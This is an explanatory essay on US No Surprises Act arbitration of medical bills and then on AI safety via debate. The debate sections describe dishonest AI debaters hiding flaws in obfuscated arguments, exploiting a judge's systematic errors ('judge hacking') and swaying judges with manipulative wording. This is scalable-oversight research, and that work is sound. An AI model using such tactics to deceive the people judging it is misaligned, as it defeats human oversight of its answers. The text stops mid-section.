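New Jersey's arbitrators decided about 50 final-offer police cases a year. Since 2022, a US federal law has sent disputed medical bills to the same kind of arbitration. Arbitrators decided more than two million of these disputes in 2025, and doctors and hospitals won about 86% of them, usually by asking for several times what insurers normally pay. The volume of cases clearly caused delays, but there is little evidence that it caused the one-sided results.

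### How a medical bill reaches an arbitrator

A patient in the US may choose a hospital that has a contract with their insurer, then see an emergency doctor or radiologist there who has no such contract. These "out-of-network" doctors used to bill patients for whatever the insurer didn't pay. The No Surprises Act banned these bills and left the provider (a doctor, hospital or air ambulance company) to settle the price with the insurer.

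The insurer first sends a payment or refuses to pay. The two sides then have 30 business days to negotiate, after which either can begin "independent dispute resolution" (IDR). They have three business days to agree on an arbitrator from a list of government-certified organizations. Each side can suggest names and veto the other's, and if they can't agree, the government picks an arbitrator at random. Each side then submits a figure with its reasons, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two figures.

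The arbitrator must consider a benchmark called the qualifying payment amount. The Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* generally defines it as the insurer's median in-network rate for the service in 2019, adjusted for inflation. If an insurer's contracts paid $180, $200 and $260 for an emergency visit in 2019, the benchmark would be $200 plus inflation. Chartock and Whaley (2025), in *Arbitration and Negotiated Prices*, list other factors the arbitrator must weigh, such as the provider's experience and each side's market share. The arbitrator may not consider the provider's list prices or what Medicare pays.

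Each side pays the government a fee, which was $115 in 2025, and deposits the arbitrator's fee. Hoadley and Watts report in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs* that the arbitrator's fee for a single dispute is between $425 and $800 in 2026. The winner gets its deposit back, so the loser pays the arbitrator. If the dispute is ineligible, the arbitrator earns nothing. Hoadley and Watts explain that Congress meant the negotiation period, the loser-pays fee and the final-offer rule to encourage compromise.

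### From 22,000 expected disputes to 2.6 million

The government expected about 22,000 disputes a year. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) counted 2,559,375 in 2025, about 116 times as many. Hoadley and Watts report that this was 77% more than in 2024, and that parties filed another 1.75 million in the first half of 2026. The figures in the table come from CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*.

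| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes filed | 1,186,812 | 1,372,563 |
| Disputes closed | 1,349,343 | 1,449,900 |
| Decisions on payment | 1,082,247 | 1,145,039 |
| Decisions made within 30 business days | 37% | 62% |
| Provider win rate | 88% | 85% |
| Provider win rate, excluding defaults | 87% | 84% |

In the second half of the year, 15 arbitrators together made about 9,000 decisions per working day and closed more disputes than parties filed. By the end of 2025, 98% of all disputes filed since the system began were either resolved or less than 30 business days old. Hoadley and Watts found that the median time to a decision fell from 96 days in the third quarter of 2024 to 25 days in the last quarter of 2025. Judged by delay, the system was much more overloaded in 2024 than a year later, even though the caseload kept growing.

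CMS attributes the delays mainly to the work of deciding which disputes are eligible. A dispute may be ineligible because a state law applies instead, for example, or because the provider filed too soon after an earlier dispute with the same insurer. Arbitrators found 69% of disputes ineligible in the first half of 2022 and 19% in the second half of 2025. Since they earn nothing from a dispute they reject, they have a reason to accept doubtful ones, but the public data don't show whether they do.

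### What the winners receive

The winning offer was above the benchmark in about 87% of decisions in the second half of 2025. According to Hoadley and Watts, when providers won in 2025, the median award was 4.45 times the benchmark, almost the same as in 2024. The threshold for the top tenth of awards rose from 12 times the benchmark in 2024 to 18 times in 2025. The median winning offer from neurology providers rose from about 10 times the benchmark in 2023 to 24 times in 2025, while the median from emergency medicine providers rose from 2.35 to 3.15 times. When insurers won, the median award was 1.05 times the benchmark.

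The Employee Benefit Research Institute estimates that the system cost employer plans $8.39 billion in 2025 (Minemyer, 2026, *No Surprises Act IDR claims cost employer plans an additional $8.4B*). Hoadley and Watts estimate a total cost of $16.6 billion that year across all types of plan, including fees and paperwork. Healthcare Dive (2026) quotes a CMS spokesperson as saying that "the system is being gamed to get higher prices".

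New Jersey's police unions often won because their demands were modest. Modest demands could also explain providers' frequent wins, but only if a fair price is several times the benchmark.

### Is the benchmark too low?

Providers argue that the benchmark understates what insurers pay, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court partly agreed in *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (5th Cir. 2026). Becker's Payer Issues' *5th Circuit strikes down parts of No Surprises QPA rule* explains that the court found the government had unlawfully let insurers count "ghost rates" and leave out bonus and incentive payments. Ghost rates are contract prices for services that a doctor never provides and so had no reason to negotiate. The Texas Medical Association's *TMA Celebrates Appellate Court Ruling in Third NSA Lawsuit* (2026) says these rules "artificially deflated" the benchmark. The ruling may force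 insurers to raise some benchmarks, but it doesn't establish how far off they were.

The evidence on that is mixed. The Regulatory Review's *The Growing Pains of the No Surprises Act* (2025) cites a Brookings Institution finding that median awards exceeded historical in-network prices by about 50%. Awards exceeded the benchmark by much more, which suggests that the benchmark is well below those older prices. However, Chartock and Whaley compared the benchmark with the prices that insurers must now publish for every contract, and found that it was only slightly below the median published price for the most commonly disputed emergency visit. Only 4% of published prices were higher than the 25th percentile of arbitration awards. This comparison is weaker evidence if the published prices also include ghost rates, because the benchmark and the median published price would then both be too low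 for the same reason.

Even a large correction to the benchmark would leave most of the excess. Hoadley and Watts calculate that doubling the benchmark would reduce their estimate of the 2025 cost by only about $2.3 billion, or 14%. The median winning demand would still be more than twice the doubled benchmark. A low benchmark also can't easily explain why some arbitrators side with providers far more often than others, since they all use the same method.

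### Do insurers offer too little?

Suppose arbitrators think a fair price is twice the benchmark. An insurer that offers the benchmark will lose to any demand below three times the benchmark. If it offered 1.5 times the benchmark, it would beat any demand above 2.5 times. Low offers could therefore produce a high provider win rate even if arbitrators are impartial. Chartock and Whaley found that insurers often offered either the benchmark or nothing at all, and they think many of these offers were protests against how the law was working.

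This explanation is easier to test than the others because the public files contain both sides' offers. Chartock and Whaley fitted the standard model to emergency disputes from the third quarter of 2023. They estimated that the arbitrators' ideal awards centred on about 11 times the benchmark, with noise of about 9 times the benchmark. On these estimates, an insurer that offers the benchmark against a demand of three times the benchmark wins about 16% of the time. If it doubles its offer, it wins about 17% of the time and pays more on average, so somewhat higher offers wouldn't have helped insurers.

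But the estimates also imply that providers were asking for far too little. A provider that asked for ten times the benchmark instead of three would still win 73% of the time, and its average award would rise from 2.7 to 7.6 times the benchmark. Large, profit-seeking medical groups seem unlikely to have missed such an opportunity for long. Chartock and Whaley don't take the figures literally either. Few offers came near 11 times the benchmark, so the model's predictions of how arbitrators would treat such offers are extrapolations. They also reject caution as the explanation, because providers would need an implausible fear of losing to make offers low enough to win this often.

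Insurers may also present their cases badly. A side that fails to submit an offer or pay its fees loses by default, and 17% of decisions in the second half of 2025 were defaults. Excluding defaults lowers the providers' win rate by only one percentage point, so missed deadlines explain very little of their success. Weak submissions may explain more. CMS officials told Chartock and Whaley that providers were "flooding the zone" with paperwork that insurers weren't matching. According to CMS, insurers often based their offers on the benchmark, while providers often cited earlier payments and contract prices.

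When only the union had hired an expert, police unions in New Jersey won almost as often as these providers, so uneven advocacy could explain much of the win rate. The public files don't include the arguments, so nobody can use those files to measure how much the paperwork matters.

### Which disputes providers file

Providers start almost all disputes, and a few companies account for most of them. In the second half of 2025, the ten largest filers filed about 66% of disputes. The three largest were Team Health and SCP Health, which are medical staffing groups, and HaloMD, which files disputes on behalf of providers.

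The fees alone give providers a reason to be selective. Suppose an insurer offers $200 for a service, the provider asks for $600, and the arbitrator charges $600. With the government fee of $115, and ignoring the cost of paperwork, the provider's expected gain from filing is

400p − 600(1 − p) − 115

where p is its chance of winning. This is positive only if p is above 71.5%. A provider that filed only profitable disputes of this kind would win more than 71.5% of them even if arbitrators would have rejected most of the demands it never filed.

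The fees hardly matter for large bills. A surgeon who stands to gain $10,000 can expect to profit from filing even with a 7% chance of winning. Selective filing could help explain the win rate for small emergency and radiology bills, but not for the surgical bills that have led to some of the largest awards.

Chartock and Whaley found that win rates differ greatly between providers. The hospital chain HCA, which gets little of its income from out-of-network bills, won nearly 50% of its disputes. Hoadley and Watts report win rates of 95% for Team Health and 96% for Radiology Partners. The frequent filers may choose their cases better, present them better or know which arbitrators to propose. Researchers would need data on the bills that providers chose not to dispute to separate the effect of selective filing from the other two explanations. An industry survey cited by Hoadley and Watts suggests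 that only about 6% of eligible claims reach arbitration.

The same numbers make the insurer's behaviour look odd. If the provider has an 85% chance of winning, then beyond its original offer, the insurer loses an average of $965 by fighting the $600 demand and $400 by giving in. Perhaps insurers fear that giving in would attract more demands. Many employers also pay their workers' medical bills themselves and use an insurer only to manage the plan, so the company handling the dispute may not be the one that pays.

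Winning also seems to create more disputes. *The No Surprises Act's Surprises* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, linked arbitration records to data on insurers' networks. The law reduced the share of providers who joined a network in the specialties and states it affected most. Provider groups' participation also fell after their first win in arbitration. A group that leaves a network can send more of its bills to arbitration. For these groups, arbitration seems to have become an attractive alternative to a contract, whereas Stevens wanted a procedure unpleasant enough that the parties would avoid it. The paper also found suggestive evidence that the insurers most exposed to arbitration raised their premiums.

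CMS's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Final Rule* (2026) has since made filing cheaper by cutting the government fee from $115 to $15 per side. In the example above, the provider now needs only a 61.5% chance of winning. Tiber Creek Group's *Things to Know About The Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Final Rule* (2026) notes that the government originally proposed raising the fee to $150, and warns that the cut could bring more disputes and worsen the backlog.

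The rule also changes when a provider can combine several bills in one dispute, a practice called batching. Providers can batch services from one patient's visit, bills for the same service to different patients, and related services in anesthesiology, radiology, pathology and laboratory work. A batch can contain at most 50 items. Groom Law Group's *CMS Announces Updates Regarding IDR Operations and Portal* (2026) reports that the change applies to disputes whose negotiations begin on or after November 1, 2026. Batching saves arbitrators some repeated work, but it makes small claims more worthwhile to file. In 2026, the highest fee for a batch of up to 25 items is $1,125, or $45 per item for 25 items.

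Other parts of the rule should reduce the load. Arbitrators will have to decide within five business days whether a dispute is eligible, and insurers will have to supply more of the information needed for that decision. These changes take effect only once the government's new online system is ready.

### Do arbitrators favour the side that brings them work?

An arbitrator earns a fee for each eligible dispute, and providers file the disputes. Chartock and Whaley model an arbitrator who wants to be fair but also wants more cases. If each extra dollar awarded above the fair price brings in k more disputes, the arbitrator's preferred award is

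fair award + (1 − α) × f × k / (2α)

where f is the fee and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the arbitrator puts on fairness. An arbitrator who cares only about fairness has an α of 1, so the second term disappears. Otherwise the arbitrator is biased toward providers, and the bias grows with the fee and with the number of disputes that generosity attracts. The model has only one arbitrator. With several, each also has a reason to attract disputes from the others.

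Until recently the public files didn't name the arbitrators. Watts and Hoadley identified many of them in a June 2025 study, *No Surprises Act Arbitrators Vary Significantly In Their Decision Making Patterns*, by matching their published fees to the payments in each dispute. Providers won between 19% and 99% of disputes, depending on the arbitrator and the year. Arbitrators who favoured providers tended to get more cases.

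CMS added the arbitrators' names to the files for the second half of 2025. Hoadley and Watts found that in the last quarter, Island Peer Review Organization (IPRO) ruled for providers in 99.4% of its decisions, with a median award of six times the benchmark. Medical Evaluators of Texas did so in 54.5%, with a median award of 1.6 times the benchmark. The arbitrators with the highest provider win rates and awards again had the most cases.

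New Jersey's arbitrators, who risked losing work if they favoured either side, showed no such differences. Under the No Surprises Act, an insurer that rejects the provider's choice of arbitrator may get one at random. Even Medical Evaluators of Texas sided with providers more than half the time.

These figures fit the theory that fees distort decisions, but they don't prove it. Providers with strong cases or unusually high demands may prefer certain arbitrators, and a veto can keep an arbitrator who favours insurers from getting cases. Comparing only disputes that the government assigned at random would remove most of this problem, but neither Hoadley and Watts nor Chartock and Whaley make that comparison.

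Habit may influence arbitrators as well as money. Chartock and Whaley studied two arbitrators who had previously worked under a New York law that required them to consider the 80th percentile of providers' list prices, which is well above the federal benchmark. Under the federal law, these two chose the provider's offer in 96% of over 43,000 disputes, compared with 84% for all arbitrators. They may have kept applying the New York standard.

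In November 2026 the government refused to recertify IPRO and another arbitrator, Network Medical Review (Casolo, 2026, *Feds deny recertification to 2 No Surprises arbitrators*). Insurers welcomed the decision, and both arbitrators said they could appeal (Parduhn, 2026, *CMS ousts 2 No Surprises arbiters as critics question impartiality*). The announcement cited failed performance standards but did not explain what had gone wrong (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Federal Agencies Deny Two Medical Arbitration Firms Recertification*), so the refusal is not an official finding that either was biased. It would leave fewer arbitrators to handle a growing caseload, although the government had certified a 17th in September (LaPointe, 2026, *HHS adds new IDR entity as surprise billing disputes surge*).

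### Is hurried judgment to blame?

Between the first and second halves of 2025, the share of decisions made within 30 business days rose from 37% to 62%, while the providers' win rate fell from 88% to 85%. If haste made arbitrators favour providers, the win rate should have risen. Watts and Hoadley also found no apparent correlation between an arbitrator's average decision time and how often it sided with providers. Providers were already winning 81% of disputes in 2023, before most of the growth in caseload.

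The data don't rule out an effect of haste, because they measure how long a dispute waited, not how long anyone spent reading it. An arbitrator might leave a dispute untouched for three months and then decide it in five minutes. Parties told Watts and Hoadley that decisions came with little more than "vague checkmarks and boilerplate language". Haste might well explain this, but careful arbitrators might also write this way, since the law doesn't require them to publish their reasons.

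Researchers could get better evidence by giving several arbitrators the same files, allowing some an hour and others five minutes, and comparing both the average decision and the spread of decisions. Until someone runs this experiment, we can reasonably attribute the delays and much of the administrative cost to the caseload, but not the 86% win rate.

### How overload would change the offers

The standard model predicts what would happen if haste affected decisions. Suppose the fair price of a service is $300, and an arbitrator who reads everything carefully estimates it without bias and with noise of $40. The model predicts a gap between the offers of about 2.5 times the noise, so the insurer offers $250 and the provider asks for $350.

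An arbitrator who only skims the files will make larger mistakes in both directions. If the noise doubles to $80, the gap between the two offers doubles too. The awards are still right on average, but each is off by about $100.

An arbitrator might instead save time by relying on a shortcut, such as the price the provider received in an earlier dispute. If that price was $500 and the arbitrator gives it half the weight, the ideal awards centre on $400. The noise falls to $20 because the arbitrator's own errors also get only half the weight. Both offers move up and closer together. If the shortcut is a benchmark of $200, both offers move down.

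| Arbitrator | Insurer's offer | Provider's offer | Average award | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | $250 | $350 | $300 | $50 |
| Skims the files | $200 | $400 | $300 | $100 |
| Leans on an earlier price of $500 | $375 | $425 | $400 | $103 |
| Leans on a benchmark of $200 | $225 | $275 | $250 | $56 |

Skimming and leaning on the earlier price produce almost the same typical error, but only the errors from skimming cancel out over many bills. The narrow gap between the offers in the third row does not indicate accuracy. The last row shows that a shortcut does little harm if it is nearly right.

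Providers' highest demands have risen sharply, while insurers still seem to offer roughly the benchmark. This doesn't clearly match what we would expect if arbitrators had become either noisier or more biased toward providers. More noise should have led insurers to offer less and providers to ask for more, and more bias toward providers should have raised both offers.

In the model, the judge's noise and bias are fixed, but a party may be able to change them. A company that files thousands of disputes, or attaches hundreds of pages to each, leaves the arbitrator less time to check any one claim. An AI debater could do the same with an argument too long for the judge to check. If the overloaded judge relies on a shortcut that favours the party responsible, that party gains even when its case is weak.

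## In theory, does the honest side win an AI debate?

An overloaded arbitrator has to judge a whole dispute after only a quick look. In an AI debate, either side can narrow the dispute to one small step, so the judge only has to get that step right. Researchers have proved that the honest side can win this way even when the full argument is far too long for the judge to read. But the proofs hold only if the judge makes no systematic mistakes about small steps and the flaws in the arguments aren't too hard to find.

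### How one wrong line can settle a dispute

Repairing the bridge actually costs $100 million, but the judge tends to believe figures around $70 million. If Alice says $70 million and Bob says $100 million, the judge would pick Alice's figure under the final-offer rule.

Now suppose the cost is the sum of five prices that both sides agree on, and Alice has to show a running total.

| Item | Price ($ million) | Alice's running total |
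|---|---|---|
| Steel | 35 | 35 |
| Concrete | 20 | 55 |
| Labour | 30 | 55 |
| Traffic control | 10 | 65 |
| Design | 5 | 70 |

Bob points to the third line. The judge adds 30 to 55, gets 85 and rules for Bob. The judge's belief in $70 million doesn't affect the ruling. Alice could have put the mistake on a different line, but she needed one somewhere, because if every line were right, the total would be right too. If Alice had honestly said $100 million, Bob would have had no wrong line to point to.

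With a million items, Alice would have to write a million lines. Irving and colleagues describe a shorter method for problems of this kind. Alice states the total for each half of the list. If the grand total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong, so Bob picks a wrong one and Alice splits that half in two. After 20 rounds they reach a single item, and the judge has checked only 20 additions and one price.

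Bob needs to know where the mistake is but, unlike a party in Milgrom and Roberts's model, doesn't need evidence of the true cost.

### What a weak judge can decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to study the limits of this method. The theory usually treats a computation as manageable if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A polynomial-time judge who checks an answer and supporting evidence from one AI can decide problems in the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check.

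A critic adds another layer. Write H for the judge's rule, q for the question, x for Alice's statement and y for Bob's reply. Alice can win if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

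One example is counting the prime numbers that have up to 100 binary digits. There are about 10³⁰ numbers, too many to test one by one. But if Alice gives a false count, Bob can halve the range about 100 times until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test quickly.

The theorem assumes that the judge applies the rule without error, but people may find the rule unnatural to follow. A debater who makes one convincing point and one false point should lose if the opponent exposes the false one, but Irving and colleagues worry that the convincing point might still sway a human judge. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and want opposite verdicts. They must be unable to fake the evidence they reveal, and they can't usefully debate a question such as how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin.

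This result removes one of the arbitration model's difficulties, that some claims cannot be checked. Noise and bias in the judge's view of the whole question also stop mattering, but only because the theorem assumes the judge checks the last step without either. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve all of PSPACE.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

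Limited debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where the error is. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They found it while testing debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is, arguing that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly halving the search range, and experts believe that factoring such numbers is intractable.

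Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard. The physics arguments were less obviously suspicious. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the debater's answer is wrong, and argues that it supports the answer. After many such steps, the debater has probably made several false claims, and neither debater knows which ones are false. The researchers thought they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

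Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. If neither side knows which, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. An honest argument with 1,000 correct steps looks almost the same to the judge, because a dishonest critic can still insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge rejects the flawed argument just because a critic says it has a mistake somewhere, the judge must reject the correct one too.

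Honest debaters can't always avoid long arguments. An expert may rightly be 90% sure of an answer from long experience but unable to write out steps a layperson could verify. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim to favour the honest side.

Obfuscation therefore brings back claims that cannot be checked. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions the honest debater has enough computing power to verify. These conclusions form a much smaller class than PSPACE.

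### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to make Alice write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob, who can predict how people would judge each step, checks them all and points to a wrong one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that the honest side then needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. A developer training an AI to draft contracts could show a human rater a small, fixed number of sentences instead of the whole contract.

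These proofs also give a reason to prefer two AIs to one. A single untrusted AI with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer to a PSPACE problem. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this result can fail when the answer depends on a "black box" such as human judgment, whose workings nobody can write down. Competition between two AIs lets the judge check such answers efficiently.

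The 2023 paper also allows for human judgments that vary at random. If the honest side wins each debate with probability two-thirds and the judge's mistakes are independent across debates, developers can run the debate 51 times and take the majority verdict, which will be right more than 99% of the time.

Repeating the debate amplifies bias instead of reducing it. If people misjudge the decisive step 60% of the time, the majority verdict after 51 debates will be wrong about 93% of the time.

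The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is how much Alice has to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in a form that an AI can judge but impossibly long in a form that people can judge. The debaters could split it into parts and explore only some of them to avoid writing it all out, but then Alice can hide the flaw again.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

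*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Alice split up the argument but no longer requires Bob to find the false part. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

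Suppose Alice's argument needs ten subclaims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither side knows which. Bob can consistently say that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true and that the argument is certainly wrong.

If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, a person will find the subclaim true nine times in ten, and Alice will gain 0.1. One time in ten, the person will find it false, and Alice will lose 0.9. On average, then, Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to guess which subclaim was false and would have been wrong nine times in ten.

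Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average gains close to this level with not much more computing power than Alice. But the number of subclaims in each round must be small, because the bound on Bob's work grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim.

A dishonest Bob can exploit the same rules. If all ten subclaims are true, Bob can still call each one 90% likely and the conclusion false. Each estimate is then only 10 points off, so Alice gains little by exposing one. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs an argument that doesn't collapse when there is a little doubt about each part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

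probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A chain of ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10. If each step has a 10% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion is certain to fail. A conclusion drawn from pooled evidence is more stable. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if 15 of those 60, or a quarter, are wrong, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 for 900 studies with the same split.

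Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With d rounds, developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. Three rounds would require about 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 1,000 if ρ is 10. An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision fixed the mistake.

If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may lose even when its claim is true, although the honest estimator can still defeat a false claim. Mathematical proofs are an example, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AIs could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and debate only the rest.

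Prover-estimator debate therefore assigns a burden of proof, as the arbitrator does in Shin's model, rather than making every claim checkable. Here the burden falls on the side that makes the claim. The guarantee also holds only on average. A judge may still be wrong in a particular debate, but the rewards favour a prover that usually answers correctly.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. The paper defines debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits (the ones and zeros that make up the question and the transcript) that the judge must read.

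Suppose the argument is a computation made up of s simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of each operation and Bob gives the position of a wrong one. The judge reads that position, the result Alice claimed there and the two inputs to the operation, which takes

log₂(s) + 3 bits

For about a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits, and doubling the operations adds only one more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length for every problem in PSPACE. The judge can't do much better, because if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read about 20 bits, and choosing them at random would save at most a few.

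The judge uses most of these bits only to find where to look, so 23 bits do not require 23 difficult judgments. But someone still has to write the full transcript, and the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models could work with as few bits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also looks for protocols that need few human judgments.

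This result suggests a remedy for overload, though it removes none of the three difficulties in the arbitration model. A judge with very little time could still check one step carefully, but the whole verdict would then depend on that step.

### When the judge is wrong about the last step

Suppose a judge evaluates 99% of small steps correctly. If the mistakes are random, a dishonest debater whose argument depends on one false step wins about 1% of the time. If the judge always makes the same mistakes, it will get about 10,000 of a million possible steps wrong every time. A dishonest debater who learns which steps these are can build a false argument around one of them. The honest side will correctly point to the false step, but the judge will still accept it.

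The bridge example shows how this could happen. Perhaps the judge believes the $70 million figure because the city's own workers will do the repairs and the judge wrongly thinks their labour is free. When Bob points to the third line, the judge agrees with Alice that the total should stay at $55 million, so the debate has found the source of the judge's bias but hasn't corrected it.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata analyse this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that this analysis shows systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough, because a judge must be reliable in the worst case, across all the claims a debater could steer the debate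 toward. They also suggest that diverse juries might help, though not if the jurors share the same bias.

Judges' cognitive biases are also a danger. In an experiment described in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who explained their decisions sided with the debater using a biased argument 62% of the time.

A dishonest critic can also attack a true step that the judge tends to reject. The honest side may be able to avoid that step with a different argument, but only if one exists and the honest side can predict the judge's mistake. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that a losing debater might complicate the debate to make the result more random.

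None of the protocols above removes judge bias. Doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate both treat human judgment as the standard of correctness, so by definition the judge can't be systematically wrong. They show how to reach the answer people would give if they could examine every step, but that answer may still be false. The 2025 paper lists systematic human error among the problems future protocols need to solve.

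Moving the bias to small steps still has some advantage. Developers can test a judge on thousands of small steps with known answers, whereas they may have no known answers for the large questions they want debate to settle. But a random sample of steps may miss the rare mistakes that a trained debater would look for.

### Values and forecasts

Some disputes don't end in a step that anyone can check. Suppose the debaters establish that the bridge repair would cost $100 million and save drivers 5 million hours. The repair is then worthwhile if an hour of a driver's time is worth more than $20. Debate has made the question much clearer, but no one can determine the value of an hour by doing a calculation or checking a record.

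The arbitration model applies again from here. If the judge's value for an hour is centred on $18, with a noise of $6, the judge will favour the repair only 37% of the time, so two AIs that want only to win will both argue against it. If the centre were $22, both would argue for it. The judge may well be biased if the right standard is what the city's residents would choose after careful thought, but neither AI has a reason to point out the bias unless doing so would change the verdict.

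Forecasts do eventually have a correct answer. Barnes and Christiano show why developers shouldn't reward an AI just for beating its opponent's forecast. If an event has a 98% chance of happening, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98% whenever the event happens, which is 98% of the time. They propose a scoring rule that accounts for how wrong each forecast is. One such rule gives each debater the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. The honest debater then averages about −0.10 and the overconfident one −0.18, because the overconfident debater scores so badly when the event doesn't happen.

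Someone has to know the outcome before applying this rule. It could work for a question about next month's traffic, but not for one about traffic in ten years if the training decision has to be made today. Until the outcome is known, the score can only reflect what the judge expects, so the debaters will tailor their answers to the judge's expectations.

The debaters could still argue about the evidence for a long-range forecast, such as population growth or past errors in similar forecasts. Irving and colleagues note that debate can combine separate considerations perfectly if they simply add up, because the opponent can challenge any one of them. They don't know whether this works when the considerations interact in more complicated ways. A forecaster's skill may come from recognising patterns in thousands of past cases, and Barnes and Christiano think debate is poorly suited to checking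 that kind of knowledge.

For questions that a debate can't settle, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that position. The opponent could win by showing that the question has an answer. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might miss a debater who should have admitted ignorance and instead gave a confident answer that the opponent couldn't refute.

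## Does AI debate help a weaker judge choose correctly?

Debate helps a weaker judge most when it supplies something the judge lacked and can check, such as a quotation from a hidden text or an input that breaks a computer program. Human judges who had to take the debaters' word for the facts did only somewhat better than guessing. Debate made AI judges more accurate in some experiments and less accurate in others. Manipulative wording can also sway verdicts, and speaking order probably can too. None of the experiments below trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts.

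Judges' accuracy can change because they learn more about the case, or because their noise or bias changes. When judges choose between two answers, noise means mistakes that vary from judge to judge, and bias means mistakes that most judges share, such as a habit of approving whatever they are shown.

### When the judge cannot see the text

In the early experiments, the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited people, mostly from a university debating team, to argue about science-fiction stories. One debater defended the right answer to a question and the other a wrong one, and both could show the judge short passages that the software marked as genuine. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single consultant. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters,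 debate had no advantage over questioning a consultant.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find an advantage with AI debaters:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

They also generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. This made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

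Debate mainly gave these judges information. They did not know the plot of an obscure story, so they began close to 50%. A consultant could also quote the story, but one defending a wrong answer had no reason to quote the passage that would expose it. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same story can quote the missing passage, much as the city supplied missing information to Milgrom and Roberts's naive judge.

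Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see everything the debaters see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* added tasks of this kind in mathematics, coding and logic. According to Carro and colleagues' (2026) summary of the results, debate offered little benefit on these tasks over letting the judge answer alone, and it could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

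### When the judge can see everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when debate helps even if the judge can see the whole problem. One AI, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic. The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 logic puzzles, all with known answers.

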